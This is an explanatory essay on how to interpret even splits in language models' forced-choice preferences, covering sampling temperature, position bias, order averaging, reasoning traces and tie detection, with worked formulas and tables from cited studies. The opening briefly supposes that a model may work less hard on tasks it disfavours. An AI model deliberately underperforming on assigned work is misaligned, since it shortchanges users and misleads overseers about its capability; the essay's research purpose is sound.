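# Telling indifference, sampling noise and incoherence apart in language-model preferences

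## What an even split between two options can mean

A good deal of recent research studies what language models prefer. Researchers describe two outcomes or two tasks, ask the model many times which it prefers, and infer from the tally what it values. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why this matters: a model may work less hard on tasks it disfavours, its preferences may conflict with those of its users, and some philosophers would base claims about the welfare of AI systems on a model's preferences.

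If one option wins nineteen times in twenty, it is fairly easy to infer that the model prefers it. A result where each option wins about half the time is harder to interpret, because several different situations can produce the same tally. The model may value the two equally, or it may have a slight preference that random sampling has obscured. It may be unable to compare the options at all, or it may follow one ranking on some occasions and the opposite ranking on others. It may also have no preference of any kind.

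### The forced-choice protocol

A forced choice is a question that requires the model to name one of the listed options, with no way to abstain or declare a tie. Several later studies take their version from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), who wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. These include the model receiving a kayak or ten dollars, Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the descriptions two at a time, labelled A and B, to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, asked which state the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter.

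A single reply is weak evidence because it is partly random. The model gives every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) a score, called a logit. Software then divides the scores by a setting called temperature, turns the results into probabilities, and draws one token. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Mazeika and colleagues left the temperature at its usual value of 1 and, in most experiments, ran each prompt ten times.

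They also asked each question with the options in both orders. Models sometimes pick an option because of its place or label, whatever it contains, and this tendency is known as a position effect. Order averaging is the standard remedy. Write p(x | x first) for the choice probability of x, meaning the probability that the model picks x, when x stands first. The averaged figure is then

p(x over y) = ½ [ p(x | x first) + p(x | x second) ].

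Mazeika and colleagues used many such figures to fit a utility for every outcome, with a statistical model that treats each utility as a bell curve.

Even splits are more important than they might seem, because many of the questions concern pairs that are most likely to split nearly evenly. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about in practice, so an algorithm chose the questions. It fitted provisional utilities, then favoured new pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

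Others have since reused the design on different material. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, gave GPT-5.1 all 10,296 pairings of 144 teaching scenarios, five times in each order. Wang and colleagues changed the design by requiring their twenty models to carry out, or at least begin, the task they chose. Economists would call the result revealed preference, as opposed to the stated preference of someone who only reports a choice.

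### The vocabulary of preference

A preference is an evaluation of one thing compared with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes two fundamental relations, strict preference and indifference. Strict preference holds in only one direction, so a person who prefers tea to coffee does not also prefer coffee to tea. Indifference is symmetric and means that the options have equal value, as with two tins of the same soup.

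Logicians usually define strict preference and indifference using a single relation, "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers x to y if, for that person, x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. The person is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is at least as good as the other, the options are incomparable for that person. Someone who is indifferent or finds the options incomparable has no answer to "which do you prefer?"

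Harder choices than one between tins of soup show why someone might believe in incomparability. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and may not regard the two losses as equal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong to Raz. Some philosophers reply that there is a definite relation between such options that we fail to see, and others that the word "better" is vague.

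Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, one is preferred or the two are tied, so only incomparable pairs make them incomplete. Many sensible people have incomplete preferences. A diner who knows which of five dishes is best doesn't need to rank the other four, though they could perhaps do so after some thought. Other pairs, such as the pyramids and the panda, may remain unranked however long someone thinks about them.

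Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefer x to z. In the usual argument for it, a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange that brings a preferred stamp. Starting with A, the collector pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original stamp and thirty cents less. Indifference should be transitive too. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee each contain one grain of sugar more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but the first and last differ a great deal. If all neighbouring cups were equal in value, the first and last would be equal too. So someone can be unable to tell two options apart without valuing them equally.

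Research on language models sometimes departs from these meanings. Mazeika and colleagues define completeness so that ties are allowed, but as a proxy for it they measure how decisively a model answers. A model with a full ranking and many genuine ties would score badly on that measure, while one with firm but haphazard answers would score well, as Mazeika and colleagues concede. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses "completeness" to mean the probability that the model's answer is one of the permitted labels, so a program that tossed a coin between "A" and "B" would have perfect completeness.

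### Five choosers with one score

Let x be the kayak and y a ten-terabyte cloud storage account, which is also an outcome in *Utility Engineering*. Each imaginary chooser below chooses x over y with probability exactly 0.5, averaged over the two orders in which the options can be presented.

| Chooser | Answers behind the 0.5 | What the average discards |
|---|---|---|
| Has a zero logit gap: the scores for the two answers are equal | x half the time, in either order and under any wording | The scores, and so the difference between an exact zero and a small gap that a high temperature has almost flattened |
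| Always picks the first option | x every time when x stands first, never when it stands second | The order, and the fact that every single answer was predictable |
| Strongly prefers x under half the wordings and y under the rest | x 95% of the time under some wordings, 5% under the others | The wording, and with it two strong and opposite preferences |
| Cannot compare the options, and tosses a coin because it must answer | x half the time, in either order and under any wording | The judgement that the options are neither ranked nor equal, which no permitted answer could record |
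| Answers arbitrarily and ranks nothing | x half the time, and the same for any other pair | The other pairs, which are the only place where the lack of a ranking would show |

The arithmetic of the zero gap is short. If g is the score for answer A minus the score for answer B, and τ is the temperature, the decoding rule that Buchanan and Foster describe gives, for a choice between those two tokens,

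P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ)).

When the score gap g is zero, the probability of choosing either option is one half at any temperature. But a zero score gap does not establish that the model values the options equally, because a model that cannot compare them, or one that chooses arbitrarily, might also have a zero gap.

A chooser that always picks the first option gets an even split when results are averaged over both orders, because it picks each option every time it comes first and never when it comes second. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several of their twenty models, and estimated them separately instead of averaging them away. Mazeika and colleagues hold that such a habit is how a model expresses indifference, but this claim needs its own evidence.

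Dependence on wording also occurs in real models. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the context in which a model is deployed changes its ranking of countries. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders as a precaution. Mazeika and colleagues, however, found that the utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated when they translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them and changed the option labels. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is robust, but much weaker evidence about close pairs, because a few reversals between neighbours would barely lower a correlation across outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike.

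In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of naming an option. When asked which of two abstract values mattered more, individual models gave neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time. The models differed widely on concrete dilemmas. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, while the Llama models still mostly named an option. Forced choice plainly hides something here, but it is less clear what, because "Depends" could reflect incomparability, a need for more context or a cautious habit from training.

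There is also some direct evidence that models answer arbitrarily. Chawla and colleagues note that language models often refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical cases, and may state that they are picking at random. Their statistical model therefore treats some fraction of the choices as fair coin tosses. Such a statement isn't decisive, because a language model that values both options equally might also make it.

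A researcher can identify the chooser that favors a position and the one that changes with the wording by separating the answers by order and by wording. This does not help with the other three choosers, because their answers to the kayak question have the same even distribution, and ten thousand more samples would only confirm that. To tell these three apart, the researcher has to look at the scores, allow other answers, or ask about other options.

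### What depends on the reading

Whether the options have utilities depends on why the split is even. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that preferences can be represented this way only if they are complete and transitive. Equal numbers are correct for a chooser that values the kayak and the storage equally, but they would misrepresent a chooser that cannot compare the two. Incomplete preferences allow only a looser scheme, in which a preferred option always gets a higher number but an option with a higher number is not always preferred. A chooser that changes with the wording would need a separate function for each group of wordings. For a chooser that picks arbitrarily, any numbers are an artefact of the fitting.

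Some of the best-known results in this field depend on finding the point at which a model is evenly split between two options. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, a rate they calculated by finding the quantities at which two fitted utilities are equal. To study patience, they offered models $1,000 now or another sum later, and fitted a curve to find the later sum that the model "values equally" to the $1,000. If the model split evenly at that point because it tended to choose by position, or because it couldn't compare the options, the curve would still yield a figure, but the figure wouldn't measure how much the model values the later sum. It is easy to assume that an even split means indifference. Wang and colleagues define the strength of a preference as the distance of the fitted choice probability from 0.5, which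 they call "indifference", and Autenrieth treats near-even splits similarly.

The possible explanations for an even split also predict different responses to a small incentive. If ten dollars is added to the kayak, a chooser that values the two options equally and wants the money should now prefer the kayak. One that cannot compare them may continue to split its answers, and one with strong preferences that depend on the wording should hardly react. The difference matters to anyone who delegates decisions to a model. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios and found that the order of preference was fairly stable, but its strength changed when they moved an option within the menu or added a clearly inferior third option. Such changes alter the choice only when the model is close to evenly split, and in those cases an irrelevant feature of the menu can determine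 which investment it picks.

A reward that fails to improve a model's work is not evidence that the model is indifferent to the reward. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted preference rankings for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. The outcomes came from the upper and lower thirds of each model's ranking, so they were far from tied. Yet blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the judges could recognise better work.

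Finally, an even split can count for or against the claim that a model has values, depending on what causes it. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the good fit of their utilities that value systems have emerged in language models. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should carry over to stronger and weaker versions of the same options. A true tie is as compatible with a system of values as a strict preference is, and an incomparable pair makes the system incomplete but doesn't refute it. Opposite preferences under different wordings are evidence for, at most, several systems of values, each triggered by different wording. If the model answers arbitrarily on most pairs, it has no preferences that could be called values.

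## Sampling noise: what temperature adds to a choice

A model might pick the kayak half the time because it scores the two answers equally. It might also score the kayak slightly higher but pick it only slightly more than half the time, because random sampling still often selects the other answer. These explanations are the easiest pair to separate, at least for a model that answers immediately, because the rule that turns scores into choices is simple and publicly known.

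### From scores to a sampled answer

The rule is called softmax. At temperature τ, it gives a token i with the score u_i the probability

P(i) = e^(u_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(u_j/τ).

The denominator covers the whole vocabulary, but it is the same for A and B, so it cancels from their ratio. Among answers that name one of the options, this leaves the formula already given for the probability of A, with g as the logit gap:

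p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ)).

Only the gap counts, so scores of 12.2 and 12.0 have the same effect as scores of 0.2 and 0.

Models usually answer with one of the labels. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that the two labels together received 0.9999 of the probability in GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, and more than 0.98 in Gemini and Llama 4. Buchanan and Foster found an exception in Llama 3.1 70B, which gave about a quarter of the probability to other tokens. Discarding those answers leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. A setting called top-p can change them, because it keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. A threshold of 0.9 would delete an answer with probability 0.08 if the other had 0.92. Buchanan and Foster switched top-p off for this reason.

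They also prove that softmax sampling is equivalent to a procedure that looks quite different. Add a random number to each score, multiplied by the temperature, and pick the token with the highest total:

U_i = u_i + τε_i.

The random numbers ε are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve on which the probability of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)). For two options the proof is short. A wins if ε_B is less than ε_A + g/τ, which for a given ε_A has probability exp(−e^(−ε_A) · e^(−g/τ)). Write t for e^(−ε_A), which has the density e^(−t). Averaging over t gives

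∫₀^∞ e^(−t) · exp(−t·e^(−g/τ)) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ)),

which is the softmax formula again.

A language model that answers in one token fits a random utility model, in which each choice maximises a utility that varies randomly from one choice to the next. The economist Daniel McFadden used the same choice rule in 1972. Economists who study people have to infer the fixed part of the utility from choices, but a researcher can read it directly from the scores of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The noise is large compared with a slight preference. At temperature 1, the difference between two Gumbel draws has a standard deviation of about 1.8, which is nine times a gap of 0.2 between two options' scores.

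The table shows the probability of choosing the option with the higher score.

| Logit gap | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.02 | 0.502 | 0.505 | 0.550 |
| 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 1.000 |

A temperature sweep, in which the same question is asked at several temperatures, thus separates a tie from a weak lean. A tie stays at 0.5, while a lean grows as the temperature falls. For one-token answers, the sweep adds no information beyond the gap, since g = τ · ln(p/(1−p)), but it helps when a company hides the scores. Twenty answers at temperature 0.1 will usually reveal a gap of 0.2, which would take several hundred answers at temperature 1.

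A position effect can hide a preference in the temperature sweep. Suppose the kayak has an advantage of 0.2 and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 1. At temperature 1, the model picks the kayak 54% of the time, averaged over both orders. At temperature 0.1, it picks the first option almost every time, so the average falls to 50% and the preference seems to disappear. Running the sweep separately for each order fixes this.

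### When a gap counts as a utility

The Gumbel result holds for every token that a language model samples, including the next word of a recipe, so it can't show that a higher score means a higher value. Buchanan and Foster need a further assumption, which they write as

u_i = κV_i + ζ.

Here V is the utility of the option the label stands for, κ is a positive number that stays the same across prompts, and ζ is a shift common to all tokens in one prompt. The shift cancels, leaving a gap of κ(V_A − V_B).

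The scores within one prompt always form a ranking because they are numbers, but nothing in the design of a language model forces the rankings from separate prompts to agree, so whether they do has to be tested. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment they mostly did. All twelve models favoured any portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk, and between 86% and 100% of the testable chains were transitive. The sizes of the gaps between scores were less stable, as the effect of an inferior third portfolio has already shown. On an index where 1 means no such effect, the models ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, and many also gave unequal scores to two identical portfolios. The order of the scores is therefore better evidence of a preference than their size. Outside finance even the order is in doubt, because Chawla and colleagues found inconsistencies that sampling noise around a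 single ranking cannot explain.

Buchanan and Foster also checked their method on a model whose utility function they had chosen. They trained Llama 3.1 8B until its gaps matched a function with a risk-aversion parameter of 0.0045, then estimated the parameter from its responses to new menus and got 0.00456. The method evidently recovers a utility function from gaps that encode one, but this result is not evidence that an ordinary model's gaps do.

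Even if they do, the same gap can represent very different amounts of value. Buchanan and Foster estimate κ at 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. In their utility function, each percentage point of expected return adds one unit at a fixed level of risk. A gap of 0.2 then corresponds to 0.13 percentage points of return for Gemma and about 5 for Llama. At temperature 1, both models would pick the better portfolio 55% of the time, although a difference of 5 points would make Gemma's choice practically certain. A near-even split is therefore weak evidence that the options are close in value, unless the researcher knows how strongly that model's scores respond to value.

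### How many answers a close pair needs

Researchers often can't see the scores. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026), which repeated seven political-science studies with newer models, describes what the companies disclose. For GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI returns the probabilities of at most the five most likely tokens at each position, and none if the model reasons first. Anthropic returns no token probabilities. Without these probabilities, researchers have to count the model's answers instead.

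Counting answers to estimate a choice probability introduces estimation error, which is the researcher's uncertainty about that probability. This error shrinks as answers accumulate, while decoding noise, the randomness of each answer, stays the same at a given temperature. If a model chooses the kayak in ten of twenty answers and the order of the options makes no difference, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.7. At temperature 1, that range corresponds to a logit gap between −0.85 and 0.85. For GPT-4o, whose κ Buchanan and Foster estimate at 0.38, this is a difference of up to 2.2 percentage points of return in either direction.

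Twenty answers is also what ten samples in each order provide, which was the usual number in *Utility Engineering*. To estimate a probability near one half with a margin of error m at 95% confidence, a researcher needs

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / m²

answers. A margin of 0.05 takes 385 of them, and a margin of 0.01 takes 9,604. Even at 385, asking about all 124,750 pairs in *Utility Engineering* would take 48 million answers.

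Taking each tally at face value also leads to the opposite error of finding preferences among true ties. When a model's choice probability is exactly one half, twenty answers split ten to ten only 18% of the time, and about one time in four they split thirteen to seven or more unevenly.

More answers narrow the interval but never reduce it to a point, so a researcher cannot establish an exact tie by counting and has to decide beforehand which range is close enough. *Do large language models rank moral values?* argues that variable choices are not irrational in themselves, but that anyone who attributes a preference to a model needs a standard for how far the probabilities must lean toward one option. Buchanan and Foster show that the information in one answer is proportional to p(1−p), which is highest at one half. They therefore recommend a broad first round of questions, then many repeats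 of the closest pairs. In their own experiment, though, they gave every menu of a given type the same number of repeats, between 20 and 50 for most models they could only sample, to compare the models on equal terms.

### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score. This removes sampling noise but also hides near-ties, because the answer is the same every time whether the top two scores differ by 0.001 or by 10.

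In practice the answer sometimes changes anyway. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on which other requests the processor is handling. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running four open-weight models fifty times on the same questions, alongside varying numbers of other questions. Most token probabilities barely changed, but about 1% changed by as much as five percentage points. Nearly all the change was in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

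Their explanation follows from softmax. Rounding disturbs all scores by similar amounts, but a change in the gap between two scores moves the choice probability p at a rate of p(1−p)/τ, where τ is the temperature, and this rate is highest when p is 0.5. At temperature 1, increasing the gap by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but one of 0.99 only to 0.991. Rounding can also reverse the order of two nearly equal scores, which a change of temperature cannot do, and at temperature zero that reverses the answer.

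Fu and colleagues used models of at most 12 billion parameters, each on a single processor, and they suspect that spreading a model over several processors adds further variation. Reports on commercial services describe similar variation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that providers don't guarantee identical outputs at temperature zero, and *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, describes the remaining variation as confined to the few items on which a model's top two answers are nearly tied. An answer that flips at temperature zero is therefore a fair sign that two scores are very close. But how often it flips depends on server traffic, so the flip rate shouldn't be read as a choice probability.

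### Models that reason before they answer

So far the answer has been a single token. Many current models first write a passage of reasoning, called a trace, and the answer depends on what the trace contains. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, write the probability of an answer as an average over all the traces the model might produce. For a choice between A and B this is

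P(A) = Σ_c P(c) · P(A | c),

where c is a trace and P(A | c) is the probability of answering A once that trace is complete.

Suppose half the traces end with a probability of 0.99 for the kayak and the other half with 0.01. The overall choice probability is 0.5, but the logit gap at the final token is always about 4.6 in one direction or the other. A researcher who reads only the final scores from one run will see a strong preference, and a second run may show the opposite one. The variance of the choice, p(1−p) = 0.25, is the sum of the average variance from sampling the last token (0.01) and the variance between traces (0.24), so almost all the randomness arises before the model reaches its answer.

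Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, observed this sharpening of the final token. They had models judge which of two texts was better, with and without writing a short explanation first, and measured the spread of the probabilities over the possible verdicts. For GPT-4o on one set of comparisons, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. They interpret this as the model committing to a single line of reasoning, which removes the initial uncertainty. But they generated each explanation by always taking the most likely token, so their figures don't show how often a different explanation would have led to a different verdict.

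Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues gave sixteen open-weight models questions in mathematics and science, paused each trace every sixteen tokens, and sampled sixteen independent continuations from each point. The most common answer could change along the way, in one example from 12 to 18. How early a trace settled on an answer varied more between traces of the same model on the same set of questions than between models or sets of questions. With sixteen continuations, the margin of error is about 0.25 for a probability near one half. The study is good evidence that traces diverge, but its questions had correct answers, so it doesn't show how much traces diverge when a model chooses by preference, such as between a kayak and a storage account.

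Temperature now acts on every token of the trace as well as on the answer, which undermines the sweep. Imagine a model that can begin its reasoning in three ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.5 at temperature 1 and always leads to the kayak, while the other two have 0.25 each and always lead to the storage account, so the model picks each option half the time. At temperature 2 the kayak's share falls to 41%, at 0.5 it rises to 67%, and near zero it approaches 100%. If the answer were a single token, this pattern would rule out a tie. Here the share shifts only because one opening leads to the kayak and two lead to the storage account. When Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues raised the temperature, the models kept more answers in contention and settled on one later, so the setting also alters the reasoning. A sweep isn't possible with some reasoning models because, as *M-GATE* notes,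 they do not accept a temperature of zero.

Reasoning can also change which option a model favours. Buchanan and Foster ran their main experiment without it, then had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing. κ rose in all four (from 0.039 to 0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example), so the choices became more deterministic. Estimated risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. A gap measured without reasoning therefore may not predict what the same model will choose after reasoning. For models that reason, it is better to sample many complete traces and record the final probabilities after each one, which is possible with open-weight models. If every trace ends near 0.5, the model favours neither answer after reasoning. If the traces end with high probabilities for opposite answers, something in the reasoning determines the choice, and the researcher can read the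 traces for clues about what it is.

### Sharper probabilities and stable averages

Training affects how many pairs are close. Denney and DiGiuseppe asked models which of two European political parties was more right-wing. GPT-6 Luna gave probabilities below 0.01 or above 0.99 in 74% of the comparisons, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 16%. They connect these extreme probabilities with post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They cite OpenAI's finding that post-training raised GPT-4's calibration error, the mismatch between the probabilities of its answers and how often they are right, from 0.007 to 0.074. Luna and Qwen differ in much besides post-training, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues made a more direct comparison between raw and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and found that the tuned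 versions had fewer competing answers and settled on one earlier.

According to earlier work that Denney and DiGiuseppe cite, a simple temperature adjustment largely repairs the calibration. This suggests that post-training acts in part by multiplying all the gaps between scores by the same factor. A factor of ten would turn a gap of 0.2 into 2, and a choice probability of 0.55 into 0.88, without changing the model's ranking of the options. Two models at temperature 1 may therefore differ in decisiveness only because their scores have different scales. This is a further reason to doubt Mazeika and colleagues' proposal that decisiveness measures the completeness of a model's preferences.

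Mazeika and colleagues tested whether temperature affected their results by fitting utilities to the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures. The mean utilities correlated above 0.99. The number of samples made more difference, at least for GPT-4o. The high correlation across temperatures supports their broad rankings. It is also roughly what the softmax formula predicts, because temperature stretches or compresses the gaps between utilities, and a uniform change of scale doesn't affect a correlation.

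Mazeika and colleagues' comparison of mean utilities across temperatures reveals little about close pairs. The kayak and the storage account might have equal scores at every temperature, or scores that differ by 0.02, which is too little to matter in a correlation over 500 outcomes that range from a gift of ten dollars to an asteroid strike. The means would also be stable if the model always picked the first option in this pair, since averaging over both orders gives 0.5 at any temperature. The comparison also leaves out the fitted variances, which affect the predicted choice probabilities too. A more informative check would take the pairs closest to 0.5, lower the temperature in each order separately, and see which pairs shift toward one option. A shift would show that the model had a weak preference. If there is no shift, the model may value the options equally or be unable to compare them,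 and no temperature setting will distinguish the two.

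## How a fixed habit of position becomes an even split

A model that always answers "A" scores exactly 0.5 on every pair after averaging over the two orders, and a weaker position habit gives the same result. If the model picks the first option with probability q whatever the options are, it chooses the kayak with probability q when the kayak is listed first and 1 − q when it is listed second. These average to 0.5 for any q.

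A strict habit of position still shows in the averaged figures. With ten samples in each order, a model that always answers "A" picks the kayak exactly ten times out of twenty in every run of the experiment. Twenty flips of a fair coin split ten-ten less than a fifth of the time. If exact ties are much more common than that among close pairs, a habit of position is the likely reason.

### The case for reading the habit as indifference

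Mazeika and colleagues looked at five random pairs for GPT-4o, and five for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on which the model had no clear favourite. On such pairs GPT-4o often leaned towards "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". They argue that this isn't a defect, because a model that has no preference but must name an option can either alternate at random or settle on one letter as a placeholder. They think many models have learned to do the latter. Averaging over both orders of the options then turns the placeholder into 0.5, the correct figure for a tie.

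They support this with an example and a statistical comparison. In the example, GPT-4o chooses between a sum of money and a car, with the options shown in both orders. At $10,000 it takes the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it takes the car in both orders. At $3,000 it answers "A" in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model responds to the content of the options, and that it answers "A" in the middle case because it has no strong opinion.

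A fixed bonus for coming first would explain the example equally well. Suppose the bonus adds 3 to an option's logit and that, without it, the money's logit minus the car's is −4 at $1,000, 1 at $3,000 and 4 at $10,000. At $10,000 the money leads by 7 when it comes first and by 1 when it comes second. At $1,000 it trails in both orders. At $3,000 it leads by 4 when it comes first and trails by 2 when it comes second, so the more likely answer is "A" both times. This imaginary model gives the same pattern of answers as GPT-4o, yet it prefers $3,000 to the car.

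A model can also lack a strong opinion without being indifferent. If it prefers more money to less, at most one sum can be worth exactly as much to it as the car. So if GPT-4o also answers "A" in both orders at $2,900 and at $3,100, its habit hides a real preference in at least one of those cases. Three sums are too few to show how wide the range of affected sums is.

Mazeika and colleagues compared utility models fitted with and without order averaging. Across a wide range of language models, averaging made the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting held-out choices, which they call strong evidence for their view. But averaging would also improve the fit if position were only a source of bias. Their utility model has a mean and a variance for each outcome but no term for position, so without averaging it attributes the effect of position to the outcomes. Similarly, if a pair of scales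 has one heavy arm, swapping the loads and weighing them again gives more consistent results, but if the left pan sinks both times, that shows only that the loads differ by less than the bias.

### Two explanations of the same answers

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, put the nuisance explanation into a formula. They study language models that judge which of two texts is better. If p is the probability of choosing x, they assume that

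ln(p / (1 − p)) = Δ + b when x comes first, and Δ − b when x comes second.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of x. Δ is the gap that the content alone would produce, and b is the position effect, which is positive if the model favours the first option. If Δ is 1 and b is 3, the model picks x with probability 0.98 when x comes first (log-odds of 4) and 0.12 when it comes second (log-odds of −2).

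Under the placeholder explanation, on each occasion the model favours x, favours y or finds them tied, and it answers every tie with the first option. The probability of choosing x is then the share of occasions on which the model favours x, plus the share of ties if x comes first. Probabilities of 0.98 with x first and 0.12 with x second therefore imply that the model favours x 12% of the time, favours y 2% of the time and finds them tied the remaining 86%. Each explanation has two free parameters and two figures to match, so both fit perfectly, and more samples of the same pair could not distinguish them.

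*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about forced choices. If a protocol leaves out ties and 60% of the recorded choices go to x, ties might make up none of the underlying verdicts or nine tenths of them, because the remaining verdicts can divide 60 to 40 in either case. The paper also reports a simulation of 1,000 comparisons, a fifth of them ties. The estimated probability of a tie came to match the true one when the simulated raters could report ties, but stayed about 0.1 too low when the simulation replaced each reported tie with a random choice. The simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often real models find two options equal.

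Zhang and colleagues show that asking in both orders separates preference from position if the judge's only bias is a position effect of constant strength. A fixed bias shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every pair. If the model instead uses position to stand in for a tie, the shift should be large when the options are equal in value and very small when one is clearly better. Telling these two explanations apart therefore requires many pairs, including some that the researcher knows to be ties.

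### What averaging does to a real preference

If position is a nuisance, averaging the two probabilities understates the model's preference. In the example, 0.98 and 0.12 average 0.55, but without the position effect the model would pick x with probability 0.73. With ten samples in each order, the model would pick x about eleven times out of twenty, which is hard to distinguish from a tie.

Cai and colleagues prove that averaging pulls the choice probability towards one half whenever there is both a position effect and a real preference. It never pulls the probability past one half. Their formula gives the following averaged probabilities of choosing x.

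| Position effect b | True gap 0 | True gap 1 | True gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.931 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.551 | 0.749 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.524 |

As a rule of thumb, a position effect of size b hides every real preference smaller than b. At temperature zero it hides them completely, as in the temperature sweep described earlier. At temperature 1 the answers still lean slightly toward the preferred option, but detecting this may take hundreds or thousands of answers.

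Averaging also shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. With a position effect of 3, a small gap shrinks to about 18% of its true size, while a gap of 10 becomes 7.7. Utilities fitted to these averages therefore make close pairs look closer than they are, relative to the rest of the ranking. Cai and colleagues show that, in general, no single set of scores can reproduce the averaged figures exactly, although an approximate fit may still be good.

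Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities fixes this. In the example, the log-odds of 4 and −2 average 1, which is the true gap and corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Half the difference between them is 3, the position effect. The calculation is easy when the researcher can read the probabilities directly, but it often fails when they are estimated from a few samples. If x comes first in the example, there is an 83% chance that all ten samples go to x, and the log-odds of ten out of ten are infinite.

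Cai and colleagues get round this by estimating one position effect for each judge from all of its comparisons together, so they don't need to show every pair in both orders. Suppose a model compares x with y, y with z, and z with x, and the question always lists the first-named option first. The content gaps cancel and the three log-odds add up to 3b, where b is the position effect. If the model picked the first option each time, a researcher who ignored position would record a cycle of preferences. In tests on real judges where only 5% of the comparisons had the order swapped, the method's predictions of human verdicts remained stable, while those of a method that ignored order became much worse. But the method relies on a constant position effect, and models do not always have one.

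### Menus that offer the same option twice

The best evidence about ties comes from Buchanan and Foster, who showed their twelve models 170 menus in which both options were the same portfolio, and so equal in value. There was one menu for each combination of an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%. A model that answers a tie like a fair coin should give each label half the probability.

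Buchanan and Foster's measure, reflexivity, is twice the smaller label's share of the probability, so it is 1 for an even split and 0 if one label gets all of it. The table lists each model's average reflexivity and the share for the favoured label that this average implies. The last two columns come from separate tests on menus of different portfolios.

| Model | Reflexivity | Share of favoured label | Transitivity | Stability when a third option is added |
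|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 58% | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 60% | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 87% | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 96% | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 96% | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 99% | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | over 99% | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | over 99% | 1.000 | 0.586 |
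| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | over 99% | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | over 99% | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | over 99% | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | over 99% | 0.987 | 0.802 |

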